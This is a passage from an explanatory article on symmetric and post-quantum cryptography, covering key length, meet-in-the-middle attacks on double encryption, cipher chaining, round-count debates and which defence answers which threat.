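| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures in the same systems | CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory, with some exceptions |
| 2035 | All remaining systems | Target for full quantum resistance |

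If a secret encrypted with RSA at the end of 2030 must stay safe for 25 years, RSA must remain unbroken until the end of 2055. For some users who can't accept that risk, the NSA suggests symmetric keys that both sides share in advance. The NSA also treats signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, as more urgent than other signatures, because manufacturers often can't update the part that checks them.

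### What a longer key costs

The four extra rounds of AES-256 add about 40% to the computation per block, and the key takes up another 16 bytes.

Some existing ciphers use even longer keys, such as Threefish, which Schneier and seven colleagues published in 2008 in versions with 256-, 512- and 1024-bit keys. The first two versions run 72 rounds and the largest runs 80, but each round is only a few additions, rotations and XORs, which ordinary processors do quickly. A 1024-bit key takes up 128 bytes and is longer than the 872 bits that Riedinger calculated for a quantum attacker using all reachable matter.

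But far fewer people have tried to break Threefish than AES, so a defender who switches to it gains protection from brute force but takes on more risk of an undiscovered shortcut. The two sides also have to share the key. ML-KEM produces a 256-bit shared secret, and stretching it to 1024 bits still leaves only 2^256 possible keys. To get the full benefit, they would have to deliver the long key some other way, such as in person.

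### Why encrypting twice does not double the key length

Encrypting twice with AES-256, using two independent keys, creates 2^512 possible key pairs. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman described a meet-in-the-middle attack that is much faster than trying every pair.

Take double DES, with two 56-bit keys, and an attacker who knows one plaintext block and its ciphertext:

1. Encrypt the plaintext under every possible first key. Store all 2^56 results in a sorted table, each with its key.
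2. Decrypt the ciphertext under each possible second key and look up the result in the table. The right pair of keys must meet at the same middle value.
3. Test every match on a second known block. About 2^48 wrong pairs will match on the first block by chance, but almost certainly none will match on both.

The attack takes at most about 2^57 DES operations instead of 2^112. EFF's 1998 machine could have done that many in under three weeks. Trying the pairs one by one would have taken it about 900 trillion years on average.

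The drawback is the size of the table, which at 15 bytes per entry fills about a million one-terabyte disks. An attacker with less memory can split the first keys into batches and go through all the second keys once for each batch. With room for 2^40 entries, about 16 terabytes, this takes 2^72 operations. Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener later found a method that needs about 2^67.

Double encryption therefore helps against an attacker who is short of memory. Even with van Oorschot and Wiener's method and 2^70 stored entries, double AES-128 would take roughly 2^160 operations to break. Cryptographers are reluctant to count this gain because it disappears if the attacker can get enough storage.

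Triple DES was designed with this attack in mind. It encrypts with one key, decrypts with a second and encrypts with a third, for 168 key bits in total. Decrypting in the middle lets the system work with older equipment, because three identical keys give ordinary DES. Wherever the attacker splits the three steps, one side has two keys. Trying every pair takes 2^112 steps, so Triple DES has about 112 bits of security.

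| Method | Key bits in total | Work with meet-in-the-middle | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DES | 112 | 2^57 | 2^56 |
| Triple DES | 168 | 2^112 | 2^56 |
| Double AES-256 | 512 | 2^257 | 2^256 |
| Triple AES-256 | 768 | 2^512 | 2^256 |

At one atom per bit, the table for AES-256 would use up nearly half the atoms in the observable universe.

Triple DES also shows that security depends on more than key length. Its blocks are only 64 bits long, so after about 2^32 blocks (34 gigabytes) are encrypted under one key, an attacker can expect to see repeated ciphertext blocks. In common modes of operation, each repeat leaks something about the plaintext. NIST stopped allowing new encryption with Triple DES after 2023.

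### Chaining different ciphers

A better reason to encrypt twice is that one of the ciphers might turn out to be weak. In 1993 Ueli Maurer and James Massey proved that a chain of ciphers with independent keys is at least as hard to break as the first cipher in it.

Any attack on AES followed by Serpent can also be used against AES alone. An attacker who wants to read a message encrypted only with AES can pick a random Serpent key, encrypt the ciphertext again, and run the attack on the result. The two keys must be independent, because if the Serpent key had to be calculated from the AES key, the attacker couldn't add the second layer.

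If the attacker can choose the plaintexts, the chain is as strong as its strongest cipher, whatever the order. Maurer and Massey showed that this can fail when the attacker relies on patterns in ordinary messages. For example, the second cipher might protect English text well but leak blocks of some unusual form, and a badly designed first cipher could turn English into those blocks.

The problem goes away if the order of the ciphers doesn't affect the result. ChaCha and AES in counter mode both generate a random-looking stream and XOR it with the message, so swapping them doesn't change the ciphertext. Using both, with independent keys, is at least as secure as using the stronger one alone.

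Neither result proves that a chain is stronger than its best cipher. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proved a gain for triple encryption in 2006, but they assumed ideal ciphers, which have no structure to exploit. For DES's key and block sizes, their proof guarantees security up to about 2^78 steps, well short of the 2^112 that the best general attack needs.

Adding a second 256-bit cipher may add as little as one bit of security against brute force. But if somebody finds a shortcut that breaks the first cipher, the second still provides its full 256 bits. Using both ciphers takes the defender roughly twice the computation.

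Public-key systems can use the same idea. A hybrid key agreement derives the key from both an older method and a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. BSI's guideline recommends hybrids, according to ayedo's *Why Classical Public-Key Cryptography is Structurally Phasing Out*. The NSA generally doesn't want them, arguing that they complicate the software and force a second migration later, and that more security products fail because of errors in code or configuration than because of broken algorithms.

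The NSA has a point about code, but the November 2026 lattice papers are a reminder that algorithms can also become less secure unexpectedly. The usual hybrid, elliptic curves with ML-KEM, protects against an attack on lattices that runs on ordinary computers. It wouldn't help against a practical quantum attack on lattices, because the same quantum computer could probably break the elliptic curve too.

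### How many rounds are enough

Cryptographers disagree about how much safety margin a cipher needs. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) argued that many ciphers run more rounds than the evidence justifies. The table compares the round counts in the 2019 version of the paper, which he has since revised, with those Schneier suggested in 2009 after the related-key attack on AES-256.

| Cipher | Standard rounds | Aumasson | Schneier |
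|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| AES-192 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 28 |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | no figure |

Aumasson says that designers set the number of rounds high to avoid having their cipher broken during a competition, and that hardly anyone revisits the number afterwards. *Too Much Crypto explained*, a summary that GPT 5.5 drafted and Aumasson edited heavily, compares ciphers to bridges, which need a safety margin but needn't carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. Aumasson regards most attacks on reduced-round ciphers as good news, since they show that capable people tried to break the full version and failed. Attackers almost never get into a real system by breaking a modern cipher.

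One of his calculations is badly wrong. To show how little a 2^100 attack on AES-128 would matter, he imagines ten billion processor cores that each test ten billion keys per second. He says they would take more than 12,000 years to reach a one-in-a-million chance of success. That chance requires testing about 2^80 keys, and the cores would test 10^20 keys per second, so they would take a little over 12,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours. Nobody has ten billion such cores, but an attack of that size would be much more worrying than he suggests.

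Aumasson's main argument is that attacks on modern ciphers level off after the first years of study. AES supports this, since researchers had reached seven rounds by 2000 and are still at seven for AES-128, even with the help of AI. ChaCha fits the argument less well. In 2019 Aumasson put the best attack on seven rounds at about 2^238 steps, while Fluri and colleagues list it at 2^148, so human researchers cut the number of steps by a factor of about 2^90 in seven years. The attack is still far from practical, but Aumasson had proposed a version of ChaCha with only eight rounds.

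AI gives people on Schneier's side a new argument. A security margin based on the pace of human cryptanalysis could be too small if machines do decades of that work in a few years. Anthropic's claimed attack on 13-round LEA, if it holds up, cut the work by a factor of about 2^44 in one step. Aumasson assumes that P ≠ NP and sets quantum search aside. He isn't trying to defend against a superintelligence, and he says that people whose enemy is an agency like the NSA probably need something other than cryptography.

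For AES, using too few rounds would do more harm than using too many. Dropping AES-128 to nine rounds would make it about 10% faster, and raising it to 16 would add 60% to the computation. That extra computation is worthwhile for an archive that must stay secret for fifty years, because nobody can later add rounds to a copy the attacker already has. Aumasson's case for fewer rounds is stronger for data that loses its value within days, and for ciphers like ChaCha, where his version would run two and a half times as fast.

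### Which defence answers which threat

A longer key doesn't help if the attack doesn't rely on searching through possible keys. DES derives its 16 round keys from 56 bits. Choosing the round keys independently would make the key 768 bits long, but Biham and Shamir found that differential cryptanalysis would still break this version with about 2^61 chosen plaintexts.

| Threat | What helps |
|---|---|
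| Faster computers, quantum key search, or many targets at once | A longer key |
| Gradual improvement of known attacks on a cipher | More rounds |
| A surprise attack that breaks one cipher completely | A second cipher of a different design, with its own key |
| A break of one public-key method | A hybrid of methods based on different problems, or keys delivered by hand |
| Any of these, for messages not yet sent | Quick replacement |

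No current standard offers AES with 16 rounds, so someone who wants a larger security margin would do better to add a second cipher than to modify AES themselves.

Replacing algorithms quickly shortens y in Mosca's rule. MeriTalk reports that after the lattice papers came out, CIRG and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to build systems that can change algorithms quickly. Applications and devices often ship with their own encryption code, which slows replacement because an organisation has to update each one separately. The NSA wants buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms. The White House order also calls for guidance on a machine-readable inventory of the cryptography in each product, since an organisation can't replace a cipher it doesn't know it is using.

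Supporting several algorithms has its own risk. In the 2015 Logjam attack, someone who controlled the network could make two computers fall back to an obsolete 512-bit key agreement that both still accepted. An organisation that adopts a stronger method therefore also has to switch off the old one.
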